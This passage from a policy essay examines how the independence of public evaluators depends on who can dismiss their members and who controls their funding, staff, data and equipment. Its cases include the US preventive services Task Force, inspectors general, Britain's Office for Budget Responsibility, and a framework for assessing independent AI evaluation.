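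The hardest text for the majority was a 2010 provision requiring the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". Kavanaugh held that the word "independent" does not by itself protect anyone from dismissal, because Congress must use very clear language to do that. He thought the best reading was that members must not act as agents of the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from. Even if the word also covered political pressure, it would protect only the members' judgement while they drafted a recommendation, which the secretary could still block. A broader reading would have made the secretary's appointments unconstitutional, and courts avoid such readings when they reasonably can.

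"Independent" can fairly be read as referring to outside affiliations, but that reading gives the words about political pressure very little effect. The fallback reading is also hard to reconcile with the first half of the opinion. If the threat of dismissal makes an officer subservient here and now, it presumably does so while the officer is drafting as well as afterwards.

The Biden and Trump administrations had both argued that the secretary could lawfully appoint the members, and the argument succeeded by establishing how thoroughly he controls them. The ruling protected free preventive care for more than 150 million privately insured people, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025). If they had been as independent as Braidwood claimed, the members' ratings could not have bound insurers unless the Senate had confirmed the members.

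Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch. He would have sent the case back to the appeal court, which had never decided whether any statute allowed the secretary to appoint the members. The majority had found that power by combining a 1999 law, which told the agency's director to "convene" the Task Force, with a 1966 reorganisation plan, which moved the functions of Public Health Service officers to the secretary. Thomas thought that convening a panel was different from appointing its members, and that the 1966 plan could not transfer a power created 33 years later.

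He also argued that the Task Force was not part of the agency. The statute requires the agency to "support" the Task Force, which would be odd wording if the Task Force were part of the agency. The agency's website had said that the Task Force's work did not need HHS approval, and the government had taken a similar position earlier in the same lawsuit.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about what Congress intended in 2010. Under his reading, a president would have had to defend each nominee before the Senate, but the members' jobs would still not have been secure, because he thought the President could dismiss them at will.

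### The Task Force since the ruling

The Task Force had stopped meeting and fallen behind on its work before the secretary dismissed anyone. *RFK Jr. ousts 2 preventive services task force leads* (Becker's Hospital Review, May 2026) reports that it last met in March 2025, three months before the judgment. HHS postponed later meetings, and a government shutdown prevented one from taking place. Five members' terms ended at the end of 2025, and nobody replaced them at the time. *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel* (Luhby, 2026) lists work that stalled as a result, including recommendations on screening for autism and chronic kidney disease. The Task Force also failed to send Congress its annual report on research gaps, which helps the National Institutes of Health decide what to fund.

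The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., blamed the panel, telling a House committee in April 2026 that it had been "lackadaisical" and was not doing its job. He promised more frequent meetings. That month HHS invited nominations and encouraged specialists such as cardiologists, oncologists and radiologists to apply. It asked for the ability to review scientific evidence on preventive services, whereas in earlier invitations it had asked for expertise in patient care and preventive medicine.

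In May Kennedy removed the two vice-chairs, John Wong and Esa Davis, who had been leading the Task Force. Documents obtained by Becker's Hospital Review show that the dismissals followed a review under revised governance procedures and were unrelated to performance. Both could reapply. On 17 September Kennedy named eight new members, as reported in KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*.

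Critics object mainly to the specialists. Aaron Carroll, head of the research organisation AcademyHealth, told Luhby that the Task Force has traditionally consisted of primary care clinicians because it covers 92 topics and no specialist knows most of them well. *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members* (Stein, 2026) reports the worry that specialists will recommend too many mammograms and colonoscopies, which lead to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. HHS had not yet published the new members' financial interests, such as shares in companies that sell preventive services.

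The argument about specialists is weaker than the one about interests. A panel of sixteen could include a radiologist or two without losing its general outlook, and primary care is itself one perspective among several. But the secrecy is hard to defend after *Braidwood*. If "independent" means free from undue influence by outside affiliations, outsiders need to know what those affiliations are.

### The vaccine committee

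Kennedy had moved faster with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 of its members and chose replacements in roughly two days. The new committee voted to change recommendations on hepatitis B vaccination for infants, Covid-19 vaccines, and flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without going through the committee.

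After medical societies sued, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts suspended the appointments of 13 ACIP members on 16 March 2026, along with all the votes they had taken and the January immunization schedule, according to the plaintiffs' statement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026). His order was preliminary, so it rested on a finding that the government had probably broken the law.

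Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter that welcomed the ruling, describes three grounds for the decision. First, the CDC had bypassed a committee whose recommendations several statutes rely on. Second, the government had given no adequate reason for abandoning its usual process. Third, the new committee was not fairly balanced, since only about six of its fifteen members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.

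None of these grounds concerned the dismissals. Murphy suspended the replacements but did not reinstate the seventeen dismissed members, which left the committee unable to meet. A balance rule can stop a minister from packing a committee but does little for members the minister has already dismissed. The Task Force lacks even that protection because Congress exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 2010.

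The strongest criticism of the order concerned the judge's authority. *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate*, in Malone News, argues that a single district judge overturned the personnel decisions of a cabinet secretary with a mandate for reform. The newsletter belongs to Robert Malone, whom Kennedy had appointed to the committee. The article also argues that suspending the appointments evaded a 2025 Supreme Court decision against injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the appeal judges also had doubts about the order. One said he could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

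### Inspectors general

Federal inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct in their own departments. They have their own staff and a separately stated budget, so they are far better equipped than the Task Force. A president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, a detailed, case-specific explanation.

On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by e-mail, with immediate effect, citing changed priorities. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal court in Washington held that the dismissals broke the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the President could give the required 30 days' notice and dismiss them again, so losing their posts in the meantime was not a serious enough injury to justify reinstatement.

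Her reasoning is internally consistent, but it suggests that a duty to give notice has little force once a president decides to ignore it. Congress wanted 30 days' notice so that it could object before the inspector left, and a ruling eight months later could not give it that chance.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Members have stronger protection when they can be dismissed only for cause, but much of that protection disappeared on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

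In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld this protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for subordinates he cannot dismiss. He regarded all of the FTC's work of writing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive.

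Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution says nothing specific about removal, that the framers held a range of views on it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also predicted chaos for lower courts because the majority had left so many offices in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

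| US office | Can Congress require a cause for dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Heads of commissions that make binding rules, judge cases or sue | Almost certainly not |
| Governors of the Federal Reserve | Yes |
| Judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
| Officers whom a department head appoints | Undecided, though older decisions allowed it for some |
| Members of bodies that only investigate and report | Undecided, though the Court hinted that it might |

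The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception because of *Trump v. Cook*, which the Court decided the same day. In a narrow ruling, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a governor answer the accusations against her before dismissing her, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Most evaluators that own nothing belong in the last two rows of the table. In *Slaughter*, Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier decision had said might merely help Congress to legislate. A body that only publishes findings may therefore still be able to have members who are protected from dismissal at will. This protection is less likely to be available if the body's findings bind private companies, because the Court treats carrying out Congress's instructions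 against private parties as executive power. American drafters may therefore have to choose between binding findings and protected members.

Congress could also require Senate consent, a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. On a commission with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule would force the majority to win over at least one opponent. It would do less on an expert panel without party seats. Any of the three requirements could leave a body unable to decide anything.

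### Should politicians control the membership?

The case for political control is that the members of these panels are unelected, yet their decisions cost other people money. A Task Force rating, for example, changes what insurers must pay for, and hence the premiums that other people pay. If the secretary chooses the members and can dismiss them, voters have someone to hold responsible. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that voters then know whom to thank, whom to blame and "whom to fire". Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group, Caruso (2026) complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that officials protected from removal made policy for millions of people with no meaningful check on their power.

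Roberts also doubted that insulating officials from a president puts them above politics, since it tends to make them more dependent on Congress. Similarly, members of an expert panel with no political superior may defer to the hospitals and professional associations where they will spend the rest of their careers.

The most practical argument for letting a minister dismiss members without proving cause is poor performance. A minister who must prove neglect in court will probably leave a mediocre member alone until the term ends. This is a problem on a volunteer panel that meets three times a year, because a member who has stopped reading the papers is useless but has not obviously committed malfeasance. Still, the argument does not fit the Task Force's recent history very well. According to HHS's own documents, the two leaders did not lose their posts because of performance, and Kennedy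 complained of inactivity after a year in which his department had held no meetings.

Opponents of political control can accept that a minister should make the final decision, but they argue that an evaluation is useful mainly because the minister did not choose its conclusion. If members know they may lose their seats over an unwelcome finding, a favourable finding is weak evidence that the policy is good. Patients and doctors are also worse off if each new secretary appoints a new panel and the advice on screening changes with every election.

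The opponents seem right about removal, because a minister can take responsibility for a decision without dismissing anyone. A secretary who publicly blocks a rating has made a political decision under his own name, and voters can judge it. If he replaces the members instead, the new panel reaches the conclusion he wanted, but his decision looks like expert advice. ACIP's recommendations took effect only when the CDC's director adopted them, so the government could have openly rejected any of them without dismissing any members.

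The reasoning in *Braidwood* suggests that Congress could protect the Task Force's members from dismissal and still leave the secretary free to block their ratings. The majority relied on a 2021 case about patent judges, who were inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions, even though nobody could dismiss them without cause. The public health statute that covers the Task Force also protects the members of certain research ethics boards from removal except for neglect of duty, malfeasance or other good cause. Congress could give the Task Force's members the same protection, provided that the courts do not extend *Slaughter* to officers whom department heads appoint.

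## Who pays, and what control comes with the money?

Even members whom nobody can dismiss need money to evaluate anything. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, a small US agency that handles disputes between federal employers and unions, has an inspector general who must evaluate its information security every year. The evaluations did not happen in 2006 and 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Designated Federal Entities* (2009) that the inspector general had asked management for money to hire contract auditors and had received no reply.

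Management controlled the money, so it could stop the evaluations by not releasing it, without having to forbid them or object to a finding. How easily a payer can do this depends on how the money reaches the evaluator.

### Six channels

| Source of money | Who sets the amount | How the payer can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the host department's budget | The department | Cut or delay the money during the year, out of public view |
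| Separate line in the government's budget | The government proposes and the legislature votes | Propose a low figure, or release the money late |
| Multi-year settlement | Usually the finance ministry | Bargain hard at renewal, or add duties in between |
| Budget set by the legislature | A parliamentary committee | Cut the budget, or fail to pass one |
| Levy on those evaluated | A minister, regulator or legislature | Hold the rate down |
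| Fee for each evaluation | A fixed scale, or a bargain with the customer | Order fewer evaluations, or use another evaluator |

The host has the most power over an evaluator when it funds the evaluator from its own budget, because outsiders cannot see what the evaluator asked for. Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority relies on its department in roughly this way, as does the UK AI Security Institute, which gets its money through its parent department. A separate budget line for the evaluator shows legislators the amount and makes it harder for the host to spend the money on something else.

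Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has had multi-year funding settlements from the Treasury, whose fiscal plans it checks. These prevent the Treasury from cutting the office's budget the following spring over one unwelcome forecast, but the office may still feel pressure as the next negotiation approaches.

New Zealand's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government decisions, gets funding through a parliamentary committee instead of a ministry. The executive therefore doesn't control the funding request, but the evaluator is still exposed to failures by the legislature. In the United States, lapses in congressional funding limited the work of the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general for much of a six-month period, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*.

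A levy rarely frees an evaluator from the government altogether. *How "independence" drives governance and form choices*, which Mabbett wrote in a personal capacity while working at New Zealand's State Services Commission, counts funding by third parties as a mark of greater independence. It adds that ministers usually still set the amount. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend.

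Fees for individual evaluations are riskier because the customer can decline to buy. In *Funding Arrangements Impede Independence of Internal Auditors* (2006), GAO found that the United Nations' internal auditors depended on payment from the programmes they audited, whose managers could refuse to pay for an audit. Some proposals for evaluating AI companies would avoid direct payment by pooling money from several companies and having a third party pay the evaluators.

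### What 31 inspectors general told GAO

GAO's 2009 report describes the first two channels in unusual detail. It covers 31 federal organisations outside the main departments, from the Postal Service to the Denali Commission, which funds development in Alaska. In these organisations the head or governing board appoints and can dismiss the inspector general, who therefore depends on the people they inspect for both the job and the money.

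In March 2008 GAO sent one questionnaire to every inspector general in the group and another to every head. All 31 inspectors general and 29 of the heads had replied by September, and GAO interviewed some of them to clarify their answers.

| Answer | Inspectors general, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Had a separate line in the federal budget | 3 |
| Drew up their own budget or oversaw its preparation | 26 |
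| Received guidance from management that limited their original request | 8 |
| Needed management's approval for certain spending | 8 |
| Needed management's approval to hire | 12 |
| Had five or fewer staff | 15 |

One passage of the report puts the number who needed approval to spend at nine instead of eight. The three with a separate line worked at the Legal Services Corporation, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Reserve.

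The approvals could be very detailed. The inspector general of the National Endowment for the Arts needed the chairman's approval to spend on any activity. At the National Archives, the head of the agency approved travel, training and purchases above $2,500. Yet both inspectors general told GAO they had never had trouble getting extra money when they needed it, and so did two others on the list of eight. But the inspectors general of the labor relations authority and the International Trade Commission had been unable to get money for staff. All of these managers could use their approval power to control their inspectors general, but only some appear to have done so.

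These answers are self-reported and could be wrong in either direction. An inspector general whose chairman can dismiss them may hesitate to complain about the chairman, while one who wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate. GAO covered the whole group, so the figures are not skewed by a badly chosen sample. It did not measure whether inspectors general with more control over their money found more fraud, and it made no recommendations.

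Congress changed the rules in October 2008, just after the last replies arrived. The Inspector General Reform Act requires the head of an organisation to include the inspector general's request in its budget proposal. The President can still propose a smaller amount, but must show Congress both that amount and what each inspector general requested.

Disclosure helps only if the legislature disagrees with the executive, as it sometimes does. Bogardus (2026) reported in *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* that a spending package moving through Congress in January 2026 kept the inspectors general for energy, the interior and the environment at roughly level funding, sparing them severe cuts.

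### Giving an evaluator more to do with the same money

A government can weaken an evaluator without cutting its budget by requiring it to do more work. The inspectors general in GAO's survey spent anywhere from none to all of their working time on mandatory audits. An inspector general who spends all their time on these audits can't investigate a tip from an employee. If the legislature then orders another annual audit without adding money, it in effect decides what the inspector general will stop examining.

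For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed cutting the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office by 85 staff and nearly $22 million, while raising the department's budget by 5.7% to $118.4 billion, according to FedScoop. The department was also receiving more than $190 billion over several years under a separate law. The administration conceded in its budget documents that the staff cuts would affect the office's capacity to oversee the department. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the inspector general's budget should grow in proportion to the department's.

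Auditing probably does not need to grow in strict proportion to spending, since a contract worth twice as much does not take twice as many auditors. But a department whose spending is rising quickly surely needs at least as much auditing as before.

Slow hiring has a similar effect. An office that cannot replace people who leave loses capacity, even though its budget may look healthy for some time. Across the US Cabinet departments, the average inspector general's office shrank by 19% between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, and the offices produced fewer reports. These figures come from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies government, and were reported in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). The period also included mass dismissals of inspectors general, so smaller staffs are unlikely to be the only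 reason for the drop in reports.

### The money that the inspectors general's council could not spend

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains inspectors general's staff, sets quality standards and reviews allegations of misconduct against inspectors general. On paper, its funding was very well protected. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, CIGIE requested a budget of $22.5 million, of which only $1.85 million was to come directly from Congress. The rest would come from tuition fees and charges on its 72 member offices. CIGIE also kept its money in a "no-year" account, so it could spend unused balances in any later year.

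However, US agencies generally cannot spend even money they already hold until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, "apportions" it, or releases it in instalments. On 26 September 2025 the administration told the council that it would get no apportionment for the fiscal year beginning in October. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reported that the council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told lawmakers OMB had made this decision although the money was available. The council expected to stop its statutory work and send 25 permanent employees home without pay, according to FEDmanager's *White House Moves to Defund Key Oversight Office; Websites Go Dark*.

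The decision to block the council's funding also affected other agencies. The council hosted websites for 28 inspectors general's offices, and at least 15 of those with whistleblower hotlines went offline, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Employees at the National Science Foundation, for example, lost their dedicated website for reporting fraud. Many offices built temporary sites.

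OMB's spokesperson defended the decision by calling inspectors general "corrupt" and partisan, accusing some of them of lying, and saying that taxpayers would stop paying for it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. That January, the council's chair had told the White House that its dismissals of inspectors general did not meet the legal requirements. The timing does not prove retaliation, but OMB's stated reason for withholding the money was the evaluators' behavior rather than routine savings.

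Collins and Grassley (2025), the Republican chairs of the Senate committees on appropriations and the judiciary, objected and asked OMB who had made the decision, what legal authority it relied on, and why the council could not keep working during a review. OMB soon released $5 million for the council's committee that investigates fraud in pandemic spending. On 18 November it released nearly $4.3 million for the council itself, to last until 30 January 2026. Grassley said OMB would also conduct a "programmatic review" of the council, according to Nextgov.

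The council's account held about $27.6 million at that point, all of it carried over from earlier years, according to OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*. At the rate implied by its budget request, the council would spend about $4.5 million in the weeks that the release covered, so it could resume work at close to its usual rate if none of the money went on overdue bills. A later release added about $3.1 million for the next quarter and left $22.1 million assigned to the following fiscal year, according to OpenOMB. Keeping some money back is normal for an account that carries balances forward, but although a body that receives its own money a few weeks or months at a time can pay its staff, it will struggle to recruit or sign a long contract.

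The dispute continued after the partial release. In July 2026 a House committee approved H.R. 9725, a bill to abolish the council. Comer's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would end all the council's functions except those it assigns elsewhere. American Oversight, which opposes the bill, writes in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that OMB would take over the council's responsibilities. By late September the full House had not scheduled a vote.

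Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* that supporters of abolishing the council cite a GAO finding that it often missed requirements when it investigated allegations against inspectors general. The complaint is serious, but fixing those investigations does not obviously require giving the work to the office that had just cut off the investigators' money.

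The council's levy and no-year account protected it from a legislature that might refuse to vote it money, but not from an executive that controlled when the council could spend. A drafter who wants independent income to protect such a body has to deal with the release of money as well as its source.

### The Paris Principles and the Mexico Declaration

The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, treat resources as part of independence. They set standards for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor a country's respect for human rights. They require adequate funding so that an institution can have "its own staff and premises" and avoid financial control that might affect its independence. By that test, an evaluator with borrowed officials in a ministry's offices is not fully independent, even if its statute is good. Nobody applies these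 principles to environmental advisers, but Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority would fail the test.

Other human rights institutions judge compliance. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions has an accreditation committee with one member institution from each of four world regions. It grants an A for full compliance or a B for partial, and normally reviews A-rated institutions every five years. An A lets an institution speak in its own right at the UN Human Rights Council and vote in the alliance.

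Under the committee's published guidance, an institution should have a separate budget line that it manages itself, and the government should release the money regularly. If the legislature gives it new responsibilities, more money should come with them. Foreign donors should not provide its core funding. The text of the Paris Principles does not mention late release of funds or unfunded new duties.

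Senegal's human rights committee lost its A status in 2012 over concerns that included inadequate funding and weak independence from the government. It still had B status a decade later. Norway's human rights institution also lost its A status in 2012, mainly because it was a centre within the University of Oslo rather than because it lacked money. The Norwegian parliament created a separate institution in 2015, which received A status in 2017.

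The different outcomes point to a weakness in the sanction. A downgrade takes away the institution's speaking rights in Geneva, but the government controls the budget. A government that cares about its reputation will probably respond, as Norway's did, but one that finds its human rights institution a nuisance may be content to see it lose those rights. The judges also have some self-interest, since they run institutions that benefit from a generous standard. Their guidance is still more useful than a general demand for independence, because an outsider can check whether a budget line exists and when the money arrived.

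The Mexico Declaration covers supreme audit institutions, the bodies that audit a state's accounts, such as GAO and France's Cour des comptes. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, adopted it in 2007. Under its eighth and last principle, the executive should not control access to money, staff or equipment, and auditors should manage their own budgets. The legislature, or one of its committees, is responsible for making sure they have enough resources. An auditor without enough may appeal directly to the legislature.

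That right of appeal is perhaps the most useful part, because it lets an underfunded auditor appeal to someone other than the ministry that caused the shortage. In the United States, reviewers similarly suggested that the labor relations inspector general ask congressional subcommittees and OMB for help. But the Mexico Declaration has no equivalent of the A and B grades, so a government can breach it without any formal consequence.

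### Controlling the spending but not the findings

Taxpayers pay for these bodies, and someone has to stop them from wasting the money. An evaluator may report honest findings and still overpay its consultants. France's national auditors criticised Hcéres, the body that evaluates universities, for failing to restrain its costs, and that criticism would have been just as valid if all its evaluations had been excellent.

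Mabbett adds that bodies with more independence than they need can lose touch with the services they are supposed to influence and produce impractical findings. In her example, New Zealand set up an independent Road Safety Trust to spend the proceeds of personalised number plates on road safety. Critics said it was not funding the kind of project it existed to support, and the government appointed the head of the road safety regulator as its chair to close it down. The trust gave out grants and did not evaluate anyone, but an evaluator with a guaranteed income could lose touch in the same way.

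Collins and Grassley accepted that the inspectors general's council should use public money well, and they offered to work with OMB on reforms. They objected that OMB had stopped the money before completing any review. Their objection seems right, and it applies beyond the council. A payer can examine how an evaluator spends its money without suspending payment, just as auditors can examine a company's accounts while it keeps operating.

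The timing and detail of financial control also matter. If an inspector general needs the chairman's approval for each trip, the chairman learns which office will be visited and can prevent the visit by refusing to pay for it. An annual limit on travel spending, followed by an audit of the receipts, would catch the same wasteful spending without warning the chairman. Someone outside the host department should do the audit, preferably after the inspector general's findings are public. General rules on pay and purchasing cause less trouble if they apply equally to every public body.

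The simplest protection against a payer withholding money is to release it automatically. The evaluator would receive its approved budget at the start of the year, or in equal instalments on fixed dates, and a payer who suspected fraud would have to ask an auditor or a court to stop the next payment. The finance ministry would lose some flexibility in an emergency. A statute could let the government cut every public body's budget by the same percentage, which would save money without letting it single out an evaluator.

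None of this determines the total budget, and whoever sets it can set it too low. Publishing the evaluator's request beside the government's offer makes that choice public. If an advisory committee has no accounts of its own, its department could likewise publish what the committee asked for, including staff time, and what it received.

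## Can it judge independently with borrowed staff, data and equipment?

Much of the money that the US government spends on federal advisory committees pays for borrowed staff. In fiscal 2015 it had 1,009 active committees with 72,200 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. They cost $367.6 million, and 56% of that paid for the federal employees who supported them. In fiscal 2011 the share was about 48% of a slightly larger total, according to the report's 2012 edition.

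The 2015 figure averages about $204,000 of staff time per committee, enough for one or two officials. The average is a poor guide to any one committee, because most of the members and meetings are concerned with awarding grants. The totals have probably changed since then. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

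### How a secretariat shapes a finding

An American advisory committee needs a charter naming the agency that supports it before it can start work. That agency assigns a federal official who must call or approve every meeting and may adjourn it. The committee cannot meet without the official present. Unless the committee advises the President, the official also approves the agenda, and so can keep the committee from formally discussing a subject. Congress wanted this supervision because it thought committees were duplicating each other's work and nobody was keeping track of them.

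The secretariat's influence over drafting is less formal and probably greater. Members usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Between meetings, the secretariat chooses which papers to circulate, summarises the evidence, writes the first draft and keeps the minutes. Members can ask for changes to the wording, but they are unlikely to notice if a study was left out of the papers they received.

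In June 2025, the new members of the US vaccine committee were about to consider flu vaccines containing thimerosal. CDC staff had posted a review of the evidence, which did not support a link between the preservative and autism, but the review disappeared from the agency's website before the meeting. Robert Malone, one of the new members, said he understood that the health secretary's office had not authorised it. Members could still look up the studies themselves, but someone above the secretariat had changed their briefing.

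In this case the borrowed staff had done their job. Officials on loan often know more about the subject than anyone a small committee could recruit, and they know which files exist. The danger comes from the people who can overrule them or decide their next promotion.

A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that whoever staffs a secretariat can fill it with people likely to produce the results they want. The witness argued that this opportunity is enough to give the organisation a credibility problem, without claiming that anyone uses it. That seems right about credibility, but it is too strict as a test of independence, because every body with a borrowed secretariat would fail it, however well the body worked. A more useful test is whether an outsider could tell if the secretariat had slanted a finding.

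Under American law, most committee meetings are open, and the public can generally inspect the papers that a committee received or produced, so a journalist can compare an early draft with the final report. But the Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that the rules did not cover subcommittees. A secretariat can therefore settle a draft with a few members in private, and the full committee can adopt it in public an hour later. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to cover subcommittees, but it never became law.

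### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has its own staff but relies on models and data from other bodies. It forecasts the economy and the public finances twice a year and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal targets. With about 50 employees, it could not maintain a model of every tax and benefit, so HM Revenue and Customs (the tax authority) and the Department for Work and Pensions (which pays most benefits) run many of those models for it.

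A forecast takes several rounds. The OBR sends the departments its assumptions about wages, prices and employment. Officials run their models and return estimates of tax revenue and benefit spending. The OBR questions them, sometimes asks for changes to the method, and feeds the results into its economic forecast. That changes the assumptions, so the departments run the models again. For a new policy, government analysts estimate the cost and the OBR decides whether to endorse the estimate. If it isn't persuaded, it can use its own figure in the forecast.

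The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 makes this arrangement tolerable. Section 9 gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) access to all government information that it "may reasonably require" for its work. The OBR can also demand help or an explanation from whoever holds the information. Section 5 gives it complete discretion over how it does its job, although it must base its forecasts on the government's policies and may not examine alternatives. Appointing the chair and the two other members who share responsibility for the forecasts requires parliamentary consent.

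Under these provisions, no department may lawfully refuse the OBR a spreadsheet it asks for, so the OBR does not have to soften its forecasts to get better data. The right to an explanation also matters, because a tax model is of little use to someone who cannot question the people who built it.

A right to request information is less useful when the evaluator does not know what to ask for. At the time of the March 2024 Budget, the Treasury knew of about £9.5 billion of net pressure on departments' budgets for the coming year and did not tell the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). In a review that October, the OBR concluded that it would have made a materially different forecast of departmental spending if it had known. Richard Hughes, its chair, told a parliamentary committee that the law had required the Treasury to disclose the pressures. The OBR recommended that the Treasury routinely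 share much more detail, and the Treasury accepted.

The OBR also had access to staff and data but could not decide when to publish its judgement. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the OBR had offered one. At that time the Chancellor decided when the OBR should report. Parliament changed the law in 2024, and the OBR can now report on its own initiative if a government announces very large measures without requesting a forecast.

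An evaluator that borrows models can also inherit their errors. If the tax authority wrongly assumes that few people will change their behaviour to avoid a new tax, the OBR may catch the mistake or repeat it. The OBR regularly compares its past forecasts with what happened and publishes the results, so a persistent bias should eventually show up. Many evaluators can't check their judgments this way. For example, if a government rejects a mine after an environmental authority advises against it, nobody can measure how much the mine would have polluted the valley.

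### The early release of the November 2025 forecast

The OBR's worst failure involved equipment it did control. On 26 November 2025, journalists and others were able to download its forecast from its website nearly an hour before the Chancellor's Budget speech. The document contained the main tax measures, which news agencies soon reported.

Two of the OBR's non-executive members led the inquiry, with advice from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They found that the OBR had uploaded the file in advance to what it thought was a private part of the site. It had set up its publishing software incorrectly, so anyone who guessed the file's web address could open it, and the address followed the same pattern as earlier ones. The inquiry found no hostile attack, and no member of staff had pressed a button too early. Someone had apparently opened the March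 2025 forecast early as well. The inquiry blamed the OBR's leadership over a period of years and recommended that the OBR completely change how it publishes its main forecasts. Hughes resigned on the day the report came out.

These findings were hard on the people in charge, even though an organisation that investigates itself has a reason to be lenient. They also complicate the usual advice that an evaluator should own as much as possible. The OBR had kept a separate website instead of joining the government's common platform, partly to show its independence. The separate site protected very little, because the Treasury sees the forecast before publication anyway and would have learned nothing new from a site run by the government.

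A government-run site would still have given officials a way to delay publication. An evaluator can guard against that by fixing the release time in advance and keeping the right to publish elsewhere if the host misses it. It needs a fallback like this, as the American inspectors general learned when the websites their council hosted went offline.

### Design authority without infrastructure authority

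Evaluators of AI systems also rely on borrowed computers and data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority to these evaluators. Design authority includes choosing priorities and targets, scoring, and writing up findings. Infrastructure authority includes control over computing power, funding and model access, and the terms on which others provide them.

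Combining the two gives four possible arrangements.

| | The evaluator controls the infrastructure | Someone else controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: it can run and publish its own tests, as far as its resources allow | Dependent innovation: it designs tests that it cannot run or repeat without a provider |
| **Someone else designs the test** | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data, labour or a few tasks |

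This scheme divides design authority into two levels. An evaluator with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to score it. One with only content authority contributes questions or translations to a framework that others set. Someone who writes a hundred test questions may therefore have little say over what the results mean.

Adan and colleagues first applied the scheme to African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They began with more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers separately coded every project from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion. They rated independence as none, minimal, partial or high, according to whether the African participants could choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and continue without relying on a provider's goodwill.

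Only two projects reached the top rating, and both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours of processor time that a foundation grant paid for. Researchers at two South African universities used their own computers and cloud services they paid for to build SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether software can detect sentiment.

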